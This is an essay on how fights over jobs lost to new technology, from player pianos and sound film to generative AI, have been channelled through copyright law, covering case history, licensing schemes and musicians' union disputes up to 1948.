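# Why fights over jobs lost to new technology are fought through intellectual property law

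## What the law offers people whose work a machine replaces

Copyright gives the owner of a text, tune, picture or film control over copying it. Copyright, patents and some related rights make up intellectual property law. For more than a century, when a new machine has threatened the livelihoods of musicians, writers or printers, the people involved have often ended up arguing about copyright, that is, about who may copy what and at what price. The player piano, the photocopier and the home tape recorder all set off such disputes, and AI systems that generate text, images and music have now set off many more.

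Copyright is an odd basis for arguments about lost jobs, because it does not directly concern employment. In the United States and Britain, a person who loses paid work because a machine or a recording now does it (displacement) has no general legal claim against whoever built or bought the machine. The owner of a copyright, called the rights holder, does have a claim against someone who copies the work without permission, with strong remedies. The rights holder is often not the person who lost the work, and need not have created anything. When a radio station plays a record instead of using a studio band, for example, the band members lose work, while a record company or music publisher may hold the copyright.

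### Losing trade to a rival

The rule denying displaced workers a legal claim is very old. In 1410, two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. The masters had been charging 40 or 24 pence per child each quarter but could get only 12 after the rival opened, according to *Legal History*, Boston University School of Law's database of medieval English law reports. They lost, and the court fined them for suing.

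Justice Hankford gave the reason in a Latin phrase that lawyers still use, *damnum absque injuria*, which means loss without legal wrong. A miller who earns less because his neighbour builds a second mill has no claim, but he can sue if the neighbour blocks the stream that drives his own mill. Justice Hill went further and thought the new school was a good thing, because a second qualified teacher was convenient for the townspeople.

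The masters' lawyer had a better argument. The owner of an established market had a legal right to the trade, so he could sue anyone who harmed it by setting up a competing market. The masters tried to rely on a similar right held by the prior of Llanthony, who by ancient custom appointed Gloucester's schoolmasters. Hill answered that the masters had no property in their post, only a temporary office. Chief Justice Thirning added that the prior's title was a church matter, which his court could not try. So even in 1410, the arguable right to keep competitors out belonged to the prior, not to the masters who had lost the income.

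Later judges kept the rule and clarified its limits. In *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, an early eighteenth-century case about a man who fired guns to scare ducks away from another man's decoy pond, Chief Justice Holt found for the pond's owner. He also returned to the example of the two schools, saying that a new school may draw pupils away from an old one, but its master may not shoot at them. In the Mogul Steamship case of the late nineteenth century, a group of shipping companies had cut their prices together to drive out a competitor. According to the summary on Casebriefs, a site for law students, the judges accepted that the damage was intentional but still found for the companies because they had only competed. A company that sells a machine to do a musician's job more cheaply is in roughly the same position as the new school's master.

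### Losing a job to an employer's machine

Employees are in a slightly different position because their own employer decides to replace them, but American law does not give them much more. Fox Rothschild's *The AI Workforce Shift Is Here* (2026), a law firm's guidance for employers, treats layoffs due to AI as subject to the same statutes as any other layoff. Those statutes forbid discrimination and protect older workers who sign away claims. Another, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, as Tech Policy Press' *Modernizing the WARN Act to Protect US Workers from AI Displacement* explains. None of these laws prevents employers from replacing workers or requires them to compensate workers for being replaced. When Meta's workers sued over AI and layoffs in 2026, they therefore had to make a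 different claim, that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026).

New York, Connecticut and California have adopted rules requiring employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) reports that employers nationally cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 up to the end of November, 21 per cent of all cuts. Yet no employer in New York filed a notice citing AI in the first year of the state's rule. Given the national count, it is more likely that employers there are not reporting AI's role than that AI is not driving layoffs. California's rule, which starts in July 2027, leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026), so workers there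 will learn why they lost their jobs but receive nothing more.

China is a partial exception. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports the case of Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor who checked the output of AI models until the models took over that work. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that adopting AI was not such a change, and that the lower post was not a reasonable offer. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar result for a map data collector, reasoning that the company chose the technology and could not pass the risk on to its staff. These rulings depend on a law that requires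 an employer to have a listed ground for dismissal, so they would not help a freelance translator who loses clients.

### What copyright covers, and who owns it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the basics of American copyright law. Protection begins as soon as a person makes an original work and fixes it in some lasting form, such as paper or a recording. To be original, a work only has to be made independently and with a little creativity. Two songwriters who independently write nearly the same tune have each made an original work, and neither has infringed. The owner gets exclusive rights, which let them forbid others to copy or adapt the work, or to perform or display it in public.

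Copyright protects only the expression in a work. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, anyone may use ideas, methods and facts. Style and skill are generally unprotected too. A comedian can own the text of a routine, but usually not the timing that makes it funny. This is a serious limit for people facing displacement, because a machine usually takes over their skill. An illustrator has no copyright claim against a competitor, human or machine, that learns to draw in the same manner and copies no particular drawing.

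The other limit is that copyright belongs to whoever owns the work, who is often not the person who made it. When an employee makes a work as part of the job, American law treats it as a "work made for hire" and the employer owns it from the start. Freelancers own what they make, but they commonly sign the rights over to a publisher, label or studio in return for a fee or a share of the proceeds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind* illustrates this with the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the newspaper wins, it can sell its articles as training material without changing its contracts with the journalists who wrote them. The journalists could ask for a share of the money, but copyright law would not entitle them to one.

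Tang (2025), in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, argues on similar grounds that copyright already works as a kind of labour law that mostly moves creative work from individuals to firms. Tang observes that individual authors have led class actions against AI developers, while film studios have praised the technology as an aid to creation. Studios that own scripts also pay writers, so they stand to gain if writing becomes cheaper.

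### What an owner can win in court

Under the US copyright statute, reproduced in Stanford's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, only the owner of an exclusive right can sue. The owner can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, which binds the defendant nationwide. The court can also impound infringing copies and the equipment for making them, and order their destruction at the end of the case. The owner may claim money for the actual loss plus the infringer's profits. To establish those profits, the owner need only prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then show what should be deducted.

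Actual loss is often small or hard to prove. As Sprigman (2024) sets out, a copyright owner who wins in an American court may instead choose statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work that the court picks from a fixed range. The owner does not have to prove any lost sales, but must normally have registered the work before the infringement began. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. The sum can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful and fall to $200 if it was innocent. A company that infringed 100,000 registered books would owe $75 million at the ordinary minimum, and as much as $15 billion if a court found the infringement wilful and awarded the maximum.

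### Fair use

The main American defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. WashU's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* reproduces the statute, which gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of the purposes Congress had in mind. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors:

1. Why the defendant copied. Commercial copying counts against the defendant, and copying that serves a new purpose counts in favour.
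2. What kind of work it was. Borrowing from a factual work is easier to justify than borrowing from a novel.
3. How much the defendant took, and whether it was the heart of the work.
4. What the copying does to the market for the work, or to its value.

Stetson University's *Fair Use Clause* contains the wording of the first three factors. The fourth is the closest copyright comes to the schoolmasters' complaint, since a judge has to consider lost trade, but only in the market for a particular work. A pirated copy harms that market when people buy it in place of the original. A savage review may destroy just as many sales, but that loss doesn't count because nobody reads the review as a substitute for the book. "Market dilution", a theory from the AI lawsuits, concerns whether harm from a large number of new works can count even if they copy none of the old ones.

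### Four ways of dividing the money

If the owner has a claim, someone still has to set a price, and there are four common ways to do it. Under a plain exclusive right, the owner names a price or refuses permission. Under a compulsory licence, the owner cannot refuse, and anyone who pays a fixed rate may use the work. Stanford lists one such licence, for making recordings of songs, in section 115 of the Copyright Act. A levy is a charge on devices, blank media or services, and a public or private body distributes the money. In collective licensing, many owners appoint one organisation to sell permission for all their works, usually for a single fee.

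Suppose a company sells 2,000 machines that can play 1,000 songs. A publisher owns the rights to 900 of the songs, and a songwriter has kept the rights to the other 100. Fifty musicians who used to play the songs in hotels lose their jobs to the machines.

- With exclusive rights, the publisher charges $50 a song and the songwriter refuses to deal, so the company leaves those 100 songs out.
- With a compulsory licence, the rate is $20 a song.
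- With a levy, the company pays $10 a machine. Half goes to the owners in proportion to their songs and half to a fund for the musicians.
- With collective licensing, a society charges $30,000, keeps a tenth for its costs and divides the rest by number of plays, of which the songwriter's songs get a fifth.

| Arrangement | Publisher | Songwriter | Fifty musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right | $45,000 | $0 | $0 |
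| Compulsory licence | $18,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Levy | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Collective licensing | $21,600 | $5,400 | $0 |

Different assumptions would reorder the first two columns but would change the musicians' column less. The musicians own no songs, so they are paid only if a scheme includes them, as the levy does here at $200 each. Many real levies pay only rights holders. The exclusive right is also the only arrangement that lets an owner keep songs off the machine altogether.

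### Strikes, and why freelancers can rarely use them

Workers can also bargain over the job itself. During the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, the studios at first refused to guarantee that they would not replace writers' rooms with AI-generated scripts. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, the writers had little power to change copyright doctrine, so they used contract negotiations to protect the place of human writers while keeping the freedom to use AI as a tool. A union can ask for things no copyright owner can, such as minimum staffing, but the resulting contract binds only the employers who sign it.

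In the United States, collective bargaining is mostly open to employees. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on prices, and a freelance composer or novelist counts as a small business. Freelancers who agree on a minimum fee, or jointly refuse to supply a publisher that uses AI, risk a price-fixing case and triple damages. Congress exempted union activity in the Clayton Act of 1914 and again in the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, but courts have generally limited the exemption to employees. In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court denied it to the Dramatists Guild, which had negotiated a standard contract for playwrights, because playwrights were not the producers' employees.

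The line between employees and contractors is not absolute. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the musicians' union regulate the prices of bandleaders who were independent contractors, because they competed with its members for work. In 2022 another appeals court protected Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race in a dispute over pay, though they too were contractors, because the dispute concerned only their labour. That reasoning might help an illustrator who works by the day, but probably not a novelist who licenses a finished book. Composers can license their work jointly through societies such as ASCAP, which has operated since 1941 under a settlement with the Justice Department. But these societies license existing songs and cannot demand that a film studio hire a person to write the next score.

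Because Hollywood screenwriters work as employees, they may strike, but the studio owns their scripts. Novelists keep their copyrights but are not allowed to organise a boycott over fees. They can sue together, and the claim available to them is infringement.

The person who loses work to a machine is often not the person who owns the relevant right, and paying the owner need not slow the machine's spread. Each dispute from the player piano onwards therefore calls for three separate questions: who lost work, who held the right and could therefore sue or sell permission, and what happened to the machine.

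## Player pianos and printers: copyright bargains of 1891 and 1909

People can gain from copyright without owning any. In 1891 the American printing unions persuaded Congress to make authors' copyrights depend on giving work to typesetters in the United States.

Until 1891, foreign authors could not get American copyright. American firms reprinted Scott and Dickens without asking or paying, according to a staff history in the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *Amending the Requirements of the Manufacturing Clause of the Copyright Law* (1986). This hurt American writers too, since publishers had little reason to pay them when English novels were free to reprint. Foreign and American writers petitioned Congress in 1837, but printers and their unions held off reform for more than fifty years.

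The Act of 1891 was a compromise that offered copyright to authors from countries that gave Americans similar rights, but only if their books were printed from type set in the United States. It also banned imports of foreign editions of those books. Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, wrote ten years later that Congress had adopted this manufacturing clause "at the instance of the typographical unions" (Wright (1901), in *A Report on the Effect of the International Copyright Law*).

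Foreign labour, rather than a machine, threatened the printers. GATT's *United States Manufacturing Clause* (1984), a ruling under the international trade agreement of the time, explains that Congress feared foreign competition would overwhelm a young industry. The clause governed only where typesetting took place, so a Boston publisher who replaced his typesetters with a machine would have kept his copyrights.

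### How many jobs the clause protected

In 1900 the Senate asked Wright to find out how the Act had affected labour, production and wages, but he could not get the figures. Some members of the International Typographical Union told him that the Act had done printers no real good. They said that before 1891 several firms might each have set type for the same English novel, and now only one did. They also complained of illegally imported printing plates, but could not give an example.

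Publishers disagreed about how much the clause had achieved. Houghton, Mifflin told Wright that the clause had brought in some work, because English publishers were having plates made in America and shipping a duplicate set home. L. C. Page & Co. thought it had achieved very little, because most English books sold too few copies in America to repay the cost of setting them again, so their publishers went without American copyright and exported printed sheets or duplicate plates. If Page was right, the clause created typesetting work mainly on books that publishers expected to sell well.

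Congress gradually narrowed the clause, and from 1954 it applied mostly to American authors. The Copyright Act of 1976 exempted printing in Canada and set an expiry date of July 1982. When that date came, unemployment was above 9 per cent, and Congress extended the clause for four years over President Reagan's veto. Boyd (1991), in *Deregulating Book Imports*, an account by a Commerce Department official, says that an alarming Labor Department study from 1981 had strengthened the printers' case. The staff of the Senate Finance Committee later collected the competing estimates of how many job opportunities would disappear without the clause:

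| Who made the estimate | Year | Job opportunities lost |
|---|---|---|
| International Trade Commission | 1983 | 732 to 3,526 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1981 | 5,000 to 9,000 |
| Labor Department | 1986 | 900 to about 23,000 |
| Consultant for the printing firms | 1981 | 14,000 |
| Consultant for the printing unions | 1979 | 40,000 |
| Labor Department | 1981 | 77,600 to 172,200 |

The 1981 Labor Department figures are hard to believe. Book manufacturing had only about 33,000 production jobs in 1984, although the clause also covered periodicals and some other printing. An opponent of the clause testified that the department itself had judged the study inaccurate and that someone had leaked it. The printing union's president said the 1986 study ignored the rise in imports from Canada after 1976. Excluding the 1981 study, the official estimates range from under a thousand jobs to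 about 23,000, in a printing and publishing workforce of 1.4 million.

A case study by the Institute for International Economics, reprinted in the hearing record, estimated that saving 5,000 printers' jobs cost book buyers $500 million a year. That is $100,000 per job, about four times what it cost to employ a worker in the trade (about $24,000 a year).

The clause ended under pressure from trade rather than from readers. One senator called it "a trade barrier dressed up as a copyright provision", and the European Community threatened to restrict several hundred million dollars' worth of American exports, including paper, tobacco and chemicals. According to Boyd, those industries then joined computer companies in lobbying against another extension, and the clause lapsed on 1 July 1986.

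### How a piano roll plays a tune

The player piano took over part of a musician's skill. Justice Day's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court case about piano rolls, describes how it worked. A long sheet of perforated paper passed over a bar with a row of air ducts. The paper kept each duct sealed until a hole came past and let in air, which set off a pneumatic device that sounded a note. The hole's position across the paper determined the note, and the hole's length determined how long the note lasted. The quality of the performance still depended largely on the operator's skill, but he did not need to know how to play the piano.

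Manufacturers made piano rolls in three ways. An arranger could use the sheet music to mark where each hole should go, and a cutter then made a master from which a machine punched copies. A manufacturer could also copy a competitor's roll, or have a pianist play an instrument that recorded the keystrokes. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos, and between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls were made. Manufacturers could use any published tune without paying the composer, though one firm had bought a licence from a songwriter as early as 1882.

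### Sousa's two complaints

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader and march composer, became the best-known opponent of this arrangement. In June 1906 he testified before Congress in favor of a bill that would give composers control over rolls and recordings. His magazine essay *The Menace of Mechanical Music* followed in September.

Most of the essay is about musicians and their work. Sousa predicted that children would stop practising once a machine could supply the music, and that amateurs would disappear, leaving their teachers "without field or calling". A machine that never needed a rest would replace the country dance orchestra, and the town band would vanish. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He told Congress that he had spent a summer in a large yacht harbour without hearing anyone sing, because every boat had a machine. Senator Reed Smoot suggested that people might be singing less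 for other reasons, and Sousa agreed that this was possible.

Near the end, Sousa turns to what he calls "a detail of personal interest". Manufacturers were reproducing music by the thousand without paying its composers. This complaint was true, and it was the only one the bill addressed. A royalty would not bring back piano pupils or dance bands. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, recounts that a newspaper pointed this out at the time, noting that Sousa wanted phonograph companies to pay, not to close.

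The two complaints were commercially connected. Sousa earned money from amateurs, who bought his marches as sheet music and then came to his concerts. If they stopped playing, he would lose sales. Warfield also describes how Sousa had learned to campaign in London the year before, while fighting pirated sheet music. He had cancelled a production of one of his operettas and told newspaper readers that this affected at least 300 people, including singers, stagehands and printers. In both countries, he used other people's jobs to win sympathy for a composer's claim.

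Sousa told Congress that he would not mind if a company bought one copy of his music and resold it, but companies were making a thousand or more rolls or records from that copy. S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company replied that his firm had already paid Sousa when it bought the sheet music. He asked whether he could sell Sousa a cornet and then charge a royalty each time someone played it. Cameron also accused Sousa of hypocrisy, since Sousa's band had made several hundred recordings. Sousa answered that he had taken no personal part in them. The players had earned fees for this work, and when Sousa led the Marine Band in 1890, a phonograph company paid each man a dollar an hour. Under the old law, performers were paid for recording sessions, but composers received nothing.

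### Why a roll was not a copy

While Congress debated the bill, a case on the same question was on its way to the Supreme Court. The publisher White-Smith had sued the makers of the Apollo player piano over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The composer, Adam Geibel, was not a party to the case because he had assigned his rights to White-Smith.

White-Smith argued that a composer's real creation is a sequence of notes, so copyright should cover any means of making those notes heard. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in February 1908. Justice Day reasoned that American copyright exists only by statute, and the statute dealt with physical objects. Authors had to deposit copies in Washington and print a notice on them, and an infringer forfeited "every sheet". Day therefore defined a copy of a musical work as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible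 notation". Most witnesses had said that even roll makers could not read the rolls as music, so he classed a roll as part of a machine.

Day had other reasons. The publisher's theory would have made music boxes illegal, although they were familiar when Congress passed the earlier copyright Acts. American and English courts had already ruled that rolls and recordings were not copies, and Congress had since amended the law several times without reversing them. A win for the publisher would also have given foreign composers a right in America that an international treaty denied to Americans abroad.

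The Court accepted that roll makers might be using music "for which they pay no value", but left that problem to Congress. Justice Holmes reluctantly agreed with the result. He thought anything that mechanically reproduced a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should change the statute if it was too narrow.

### Aeolian and the two-cent licence

The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos and rolls, paid for White-Smith's lawsuit. *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), a post on the legal history blog Mostly IP History, explains why a roll maker would want composers to have rights over rolls. In 1902 Aeolian had signed contracts with many of the large music publishers, agreeing to fund a test case in return for exclusive licences if the courts recognised a right over rolls. It spent $50,000 on legal fees. If White-Smith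 had won, Aeolian could have kept much of the popular music of the day off its competitors' machines.

Those competitors told Congress about the contracts in 1906. John O'Connell, who represented several New York player-piano makers, said the bill would hand the roll business to one company. He added that his clients were willing to pay composers if every manufacturer that paid could use the music. Aeolian's lawyer replied in a pamphlet that the company had not signed up every publisher and that the contracts did not cover sound recordings. Aeolian still had a large share of the music that roll makers needed.

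After the Court's decision, few members of the committees wanted to leave composers with nothing. According to a study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), they still disagreed over whether to grant a full exclusive right or one limited by a compulsory licence. Some doubted that Congress could constitutionally fix a price for someone's property. O'Connell and a representative of the American Bar Association answered that composers did not yet have a right over rolls, so Congress could attach conditions when it created one. That argument is harder to make for a compulsory licence on AI training, because authors already have a right over copying.

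The Copyright Act of March 1909 gave composers the new right, but only over music published from July of that year. An owner could still keep a song off rolls and records. But once the owner had let one manufacturer use it, any other could do the same for two cents a copy. This made exclusive deals like Aeolian's worthless. It also kept what the first manufacturer paid close to two cents, since nobody would pay much more for a song that competitors could then use at the fixed rate. In an early case under the Act, reproduced by Mechanical Music Digest, a website for enthusiasts, a court decided that the licence covered the song and not a competitor's work in making a roll, so a manufacturer who paid the fee had to cut his own roll from the sheet music.

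### What two cents was worth

The two-cent royalty was 4 per cent of the price of a 50-cent roll and 2 per cent of the price of a one-dollar roll. If every roll made in 1902 had carried one song covered by the licence, the trade would have owed between $20,000 and $30,000 for the year, less than Aeolian had spent on lawyers. Sousa's march "The Liberty Bell" earned him about $40,000, according to Warfield. To make that much at two cents a copy, he would have needed to sell 2 million rolls or records and keep the entire royalty. Sousa was still complaining in 1924 that the compulsory licence had cost him money.

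The rate also stayed at two cents until the 1976 Act replaced it. American consumer prices rose roughly sixfold between 1909 and 1976, so the fee would have needed to be around 12 cents to keep its value. Congress raised it to only 2.75 cents, starting in 1978. A royalty set as a percentage of the retail price would have risen with prices automatically.

### Who was paid

The 1909 Act gave nothing to the music teachers and dance musicians who Sousa had said would lose their work, and nobody in the debate had proposed giving them anything. The royalty went to whoever owned the copyright, so a composer like Geibel, who had assigned his songs to a publisher, could collect only what his contract allowed.

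Performers got no right either. A pianist who recorded a roll could charge for the session but had no claim to a share of the income from copies. The same was true of singers who made records. *A Circle and a “C”*, a history by the sound archivists' association ARSC, notes that federal copyright did not protect recordings until 1972.

The manufacturers could now use most new songs for a small, predictable fee, and no competitor could keep those songs from them. Player pianos kept selling until radio and better phonographs replaced them in the 1920s. Sousa also came to accept the machines. After 1909 his band recorded mostly for Victor, whose representative had been the most sympathetic of the manufacturers' representatives at the hearings. In 1923 Sousa praised Edison's phonograph for improving the public's taste in music.

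## American musicians against recordings, 1927 to 1948

The 1909 Copyright Act gave performers no right over recordings of their playing. For almost twenty years this did them little harm, because records took away few paid jobs and silent films created many. Cinemas hired musicians to accompany the films, which raised the number working in American theatres about tenfold. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, an economist's history of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), counts 22,000 players in theatre pits in 1926, nearly a fifth of the union.

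### Sound film and the theatre orchestras

In 1926 Warner Brothers showed New York audiences the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. A year later Fox demonstrated a system that recorded sound on the film itself. Theatre owners could save a great deal by replacing their orchestras. An orchestra of fifteen at the average wage of $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large theatre cost at most $15,000 to install. Union contracts delayed some dismissals, but owners had wired 2,000 theatres for sound by 1929.

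| Year | Musicians working in theatres |
|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1929 | over 19,000 |
| 1930 | under 14,000 |
| 1934 | 4,100 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

Leiter does not say where these figures come from. He relied heavily on union newspapers, and the union's Chicago branch liked his book enough to send copies to its members, so the numbers probably came from the union, which had reason to stress its losses. The Depression also destroyed jobs after 1929, but it cannot explain why the work had not returned by 1950. The 1950 count includes players at operas, musicals and burlesque shows, so cinema work had fallen further than the table shows.

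Some of the union's other claims are much less believable. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), a union lawyer's account, quotes a magazine report that the union's president, James Petrillo, was saying in 1942 that recordings were ruining the jobs of 60 per cent of its members. The union then had about 138,000 members, so that would be more than 80,000 people, nearly four times as many as had worked in theatres in 1926. Petrillo also admitted that he did not know how many members earned their living mainly from other trades.

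Few theatre players found other work in music. The film studios needed only about 200 musicians to record soundtracks, and in 1929 each vacancy in a symphony orchestra drew 20 applicants. Joseph Weber, then the union's president, refused to stop members from recording for films because he thought no union could hold back a technology for long. Instead, he spent nearly $1 million on a publicity campaign. More than three million people sent in coupons supporting live music, but the theatres kept dismissing their orchestras. By 1931 Weber had conceded that a strike by musicians could no longer close a single theatre.

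Radio both created and eliminated work for musicians. The networks hired orchestras, but most stations employed no musicians and filled their time with records and network programmes. The effect of jukeboxes is harder to assess, because many of the more than half a million in place by the early 1950s were in small places that had never hired a band. Leiter infers that hundreds of musicians lost their jobs to jukeboxes, including many who played in two- and three-piece bands in small towns, but he has no count.

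### Fred Waring's claim to his own performances

The first musicians to sue radio stations were stars. Fred Waring led a dance orchestra of about 25 players, and the Ford Motor Company paid it $13,500 for each weekly broadcast. Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation* recounts that Waring stopped recording in 1932 so his records would not compete with his radio show. In 1935 he and other well-known performers, including Bing Crosby, founded the National Association of Performing Artists, and several of them sued stations in different states.

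Waring sued the Philadelphia station WDAS for broadcasting two of his orchestra's records. The Victor company had paid the orchestra $250 to make each one, and shops sold them for 75 cents with the words "Not licensed for radio broadcast" on the label. WDAS had paid ASCAP, the songwriters' society, for permission to broadcast the songs but had paid the orchestra nothing, and federal copyright did not cover musicians' performances.

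Waring therefore relied on common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions, and won before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc.* (1937). The court held that a performer who adds something new and artistic to a song owns a property right in the performance, much as a translator owns rights in a translation. Waring had not given up that right by letting Victor sell the records, because the label on each record prohibited broadcasting it. The court thought this restriction reasonable because broadcasting a record is very different from playing it at home, and a performer can easily find out when a station does it.

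The court also found that WDAS had competed unfairly. The Gloucester schoolmasters lost in 1410 because their rival had merely competed with them. WDAS also competed with Waring for listeners and advertisers, but it did so by playing his own orchestra's records, bought for 75 cents each. Justice Linn supported Waring on this ground alone.

Most musicians gained nothing from the decision. Only performers who turned an interpretation into an independent work of art had the property right, and Waring had called famous musicians as witnesses to prove that he qualified. His own players had no individual claims because the right belonged to the orchestra's corporation, in which Waring held 98 of the 100 shares. If a station had replaced its studio pianist with Waring's records, Waring could have sued, but the pianist could not have.

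Even the stars earned little from the right to control broadcasts of their recordings. One Philadelphia station agreed to pay their association $1,000 a year for a licence covering all its members, less than a tenth of what Ford paid Waring for one broadcast. Waring won another case in 1939, in a federal court in North Carolina, but within three months the legislatures of both Carolinas had abolished the right.

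### Why Paul Whiteman lost

Another bandleader, Paul Whiteman, sued over broadcasts of his records in New York. RCA, which had made the records, joined the case and claimed the right for itself. The trial judge decided that Whiteman's contracts had given RCA all his rights in the performances, but still protected Whiteman against unfair competition. A property right for performers could therefore end up with a record company, as composers' rights had with publishers.

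In July 1940 a federal appeals court rejected both claims. In *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman*, Judge Learned Hand (1940) was willing to assume that Whiteman had once owned a right in his performances. But copyright is a power to stop copying, and the station had only bought records and played them. Any common-law right ended when RCA sold the records to the public, just as an author's ended when a book was published. After that, anyone could copy the performance from the record. Hand thought it absurd to forbid the record's owner to broadcast it if a listener could copy the broadcast and then broadcast the copy.

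Hand did not think a label could change this, since a seller cannot normally control what buyers do with the goods. He also objected that a label would give performers a monopoly with no end date, whereas Congress grants authors copyright only for a limited time. If conductors were earning too little from records, Congress would have to decide what to do about it, and he guessed that it would do nothing.

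Waring's victory still stood in Pennsylvania, where the New York broadcasts could also be heard, but Hand refused to stop them because no order could keep a broadcast out of Pennsylvania without cutting off listeners elsewhere. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case. Performers' allies repeatedly introduced bills in Congress between 1936 and 1947, but none passed, though British record companies already had a right over broadcasts of their records. By 1955 Hand's appeals court had decided that New York law no longer followed his rule on publication, as ARSC recounts, but by then the musicians had found another way to get money from records.

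### The recording ban of 1942

Petrillo had argued since 1929 that musicians were unlike other workers facing machines, because they made the product that replaced them. He later told a Senate committee that the iceman had no part in making the refrigerator and would not have made one if he had known what it would do to him. Petrillo thought musicians should therefore stop recording.

As head of the musicians' union's Chicago branch, Petrillo banned its members from recording for 18 months from February 1937, which cost them about $250,000 in wages. That year Weber, the union's national president, threatened a national ban and a radio strike, and the networks and their affiliated stations agreed to add $2 million to the $3.5 million a year they were spending on musicians. The Justice Department then advised that these agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940. Petrillo became the union's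 president that June. He soon brought in the Boston Symphony and the leading concert soloists, the main instrumentalists still outside the union.

On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making records. Petrillo had told the union's convention that members could keep recording if the industry guaranteed that the records would be used only in homes or by the armed forces. He had also promised to drop the ban if President Roosevelt asked him to. But he had made no demands of the record companies. In January 1943 he appeared before the Senate committee, where Senator Burton Wheeler asked him several times what he wanted. He eventually replied, "We want more work." He said he wanted to use Whiteman "as a club to put some of our unemployed people to work", not to make him richer.

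These exchanges appear in the National Association of Broadcasters' *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a bulletin for radio stations. The association objected that Petrillo could not give one concrete example of a musician whom radio had displaced. It added that his union had gained 20,000 members during the decade when commercial broadcasting grew fastest. In its view, he was asking stations to support people they had never employed or replaced.

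Petrillo's opponents selected the bulletin's contents from 515 pages of testimony, but the objection has some merit. A panel of the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime labour disputes, also concluded that radio had not displaced live music. Much of the work musicians lost to radio consisted of jobs that stations could have offered but never did, so there were no displaced musicians to name. The best-documented losses were in cinemas, and neither the radio stations nor the record companies had caused them.

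In February 1943 the union finally made a specific proposal. It wanted record companies to pay a fee on every record into a fund to employ out-of-work musicians. The companies refused, for much the same reason the broadcasters had given.

The Justice Department had sued under the Sherman Act to end the ban, but the courts held that the ban arose from a labour dispute, in which the Norris–LaGuardia Act barred them from ordering the musicians back to work. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in February 1943.

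### How the record companies settled

At first the companies could wait, because they had stockpiled recordings before the deadline and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press. They also recorded singers with choirs instead of bands, until Petrillo warned the singers to stop. The British Musicians' Union helped him by blocking exports of records to the United States.

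Decca settled first, in September 1943. Mars explains that Decca had been unable to stockpile many recordings and needed new ones to survive. Other companies followed, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out. They belonged to the same corporate groups as the NBC and CBS networks, and they feared that the union would demand royalties from radio next. In June 1944 the War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work and told the companies to negotiate how much to pay into a fund. The union refused to return without signed contracts, even after Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply that October. Petrillo had made his promise before any company signed, and he would not now give the remaining companies better terms than those that had already signed.

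By then the government had relaxed the limits on shellac, and Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive arrangement with RCA and signed with Decca. RCA and Columbia gave in that November, after more than 27 months.

The fee ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, and was 2.5 per cent of the price for more expensive records. Companies that rented recorded programmes to radio stations paid 3 per cent of the revenue. About 600 companies eventually signed. Radio stations paid nothing, although Petrillo had said they were his real target.

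The musicians had won this money without owning any right in the recordings. Record companies needed new songs and could not record them properly without union members. But most of the players with this bargaining power had not lost work themselves. The theatre musicians, who had lost theirs, had been unable to close even one cinema. In 1942, players whom the record companies still wanted gave up their recording fees for two years to help the theatre musicians and other unemployed members. Hollywood's writers had a similar advantage in 2023 because the studios still needed them.

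### What the first fund bought

The companies paid more than $4.5 million into the fund under these contracts, and the union spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1950. The money paid for almost 19,000 free performances at schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. Leiter reports more than 450,000 single engagements, or about $10 each. (The book prints the number as "450,00", but the money and the number of performances fit 450,000.) Mars says the fund paid 45,000 musicians, which would match Leiter's figure if each played about ten times.

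The fund paid for little work compared with what musicians had lost. In 1929 theatre musicians together earned almost $1 million a week, so the whole fund would have covered their wages for about five weeks. Spread across the union, it paid for roughly one engagement a year per member.

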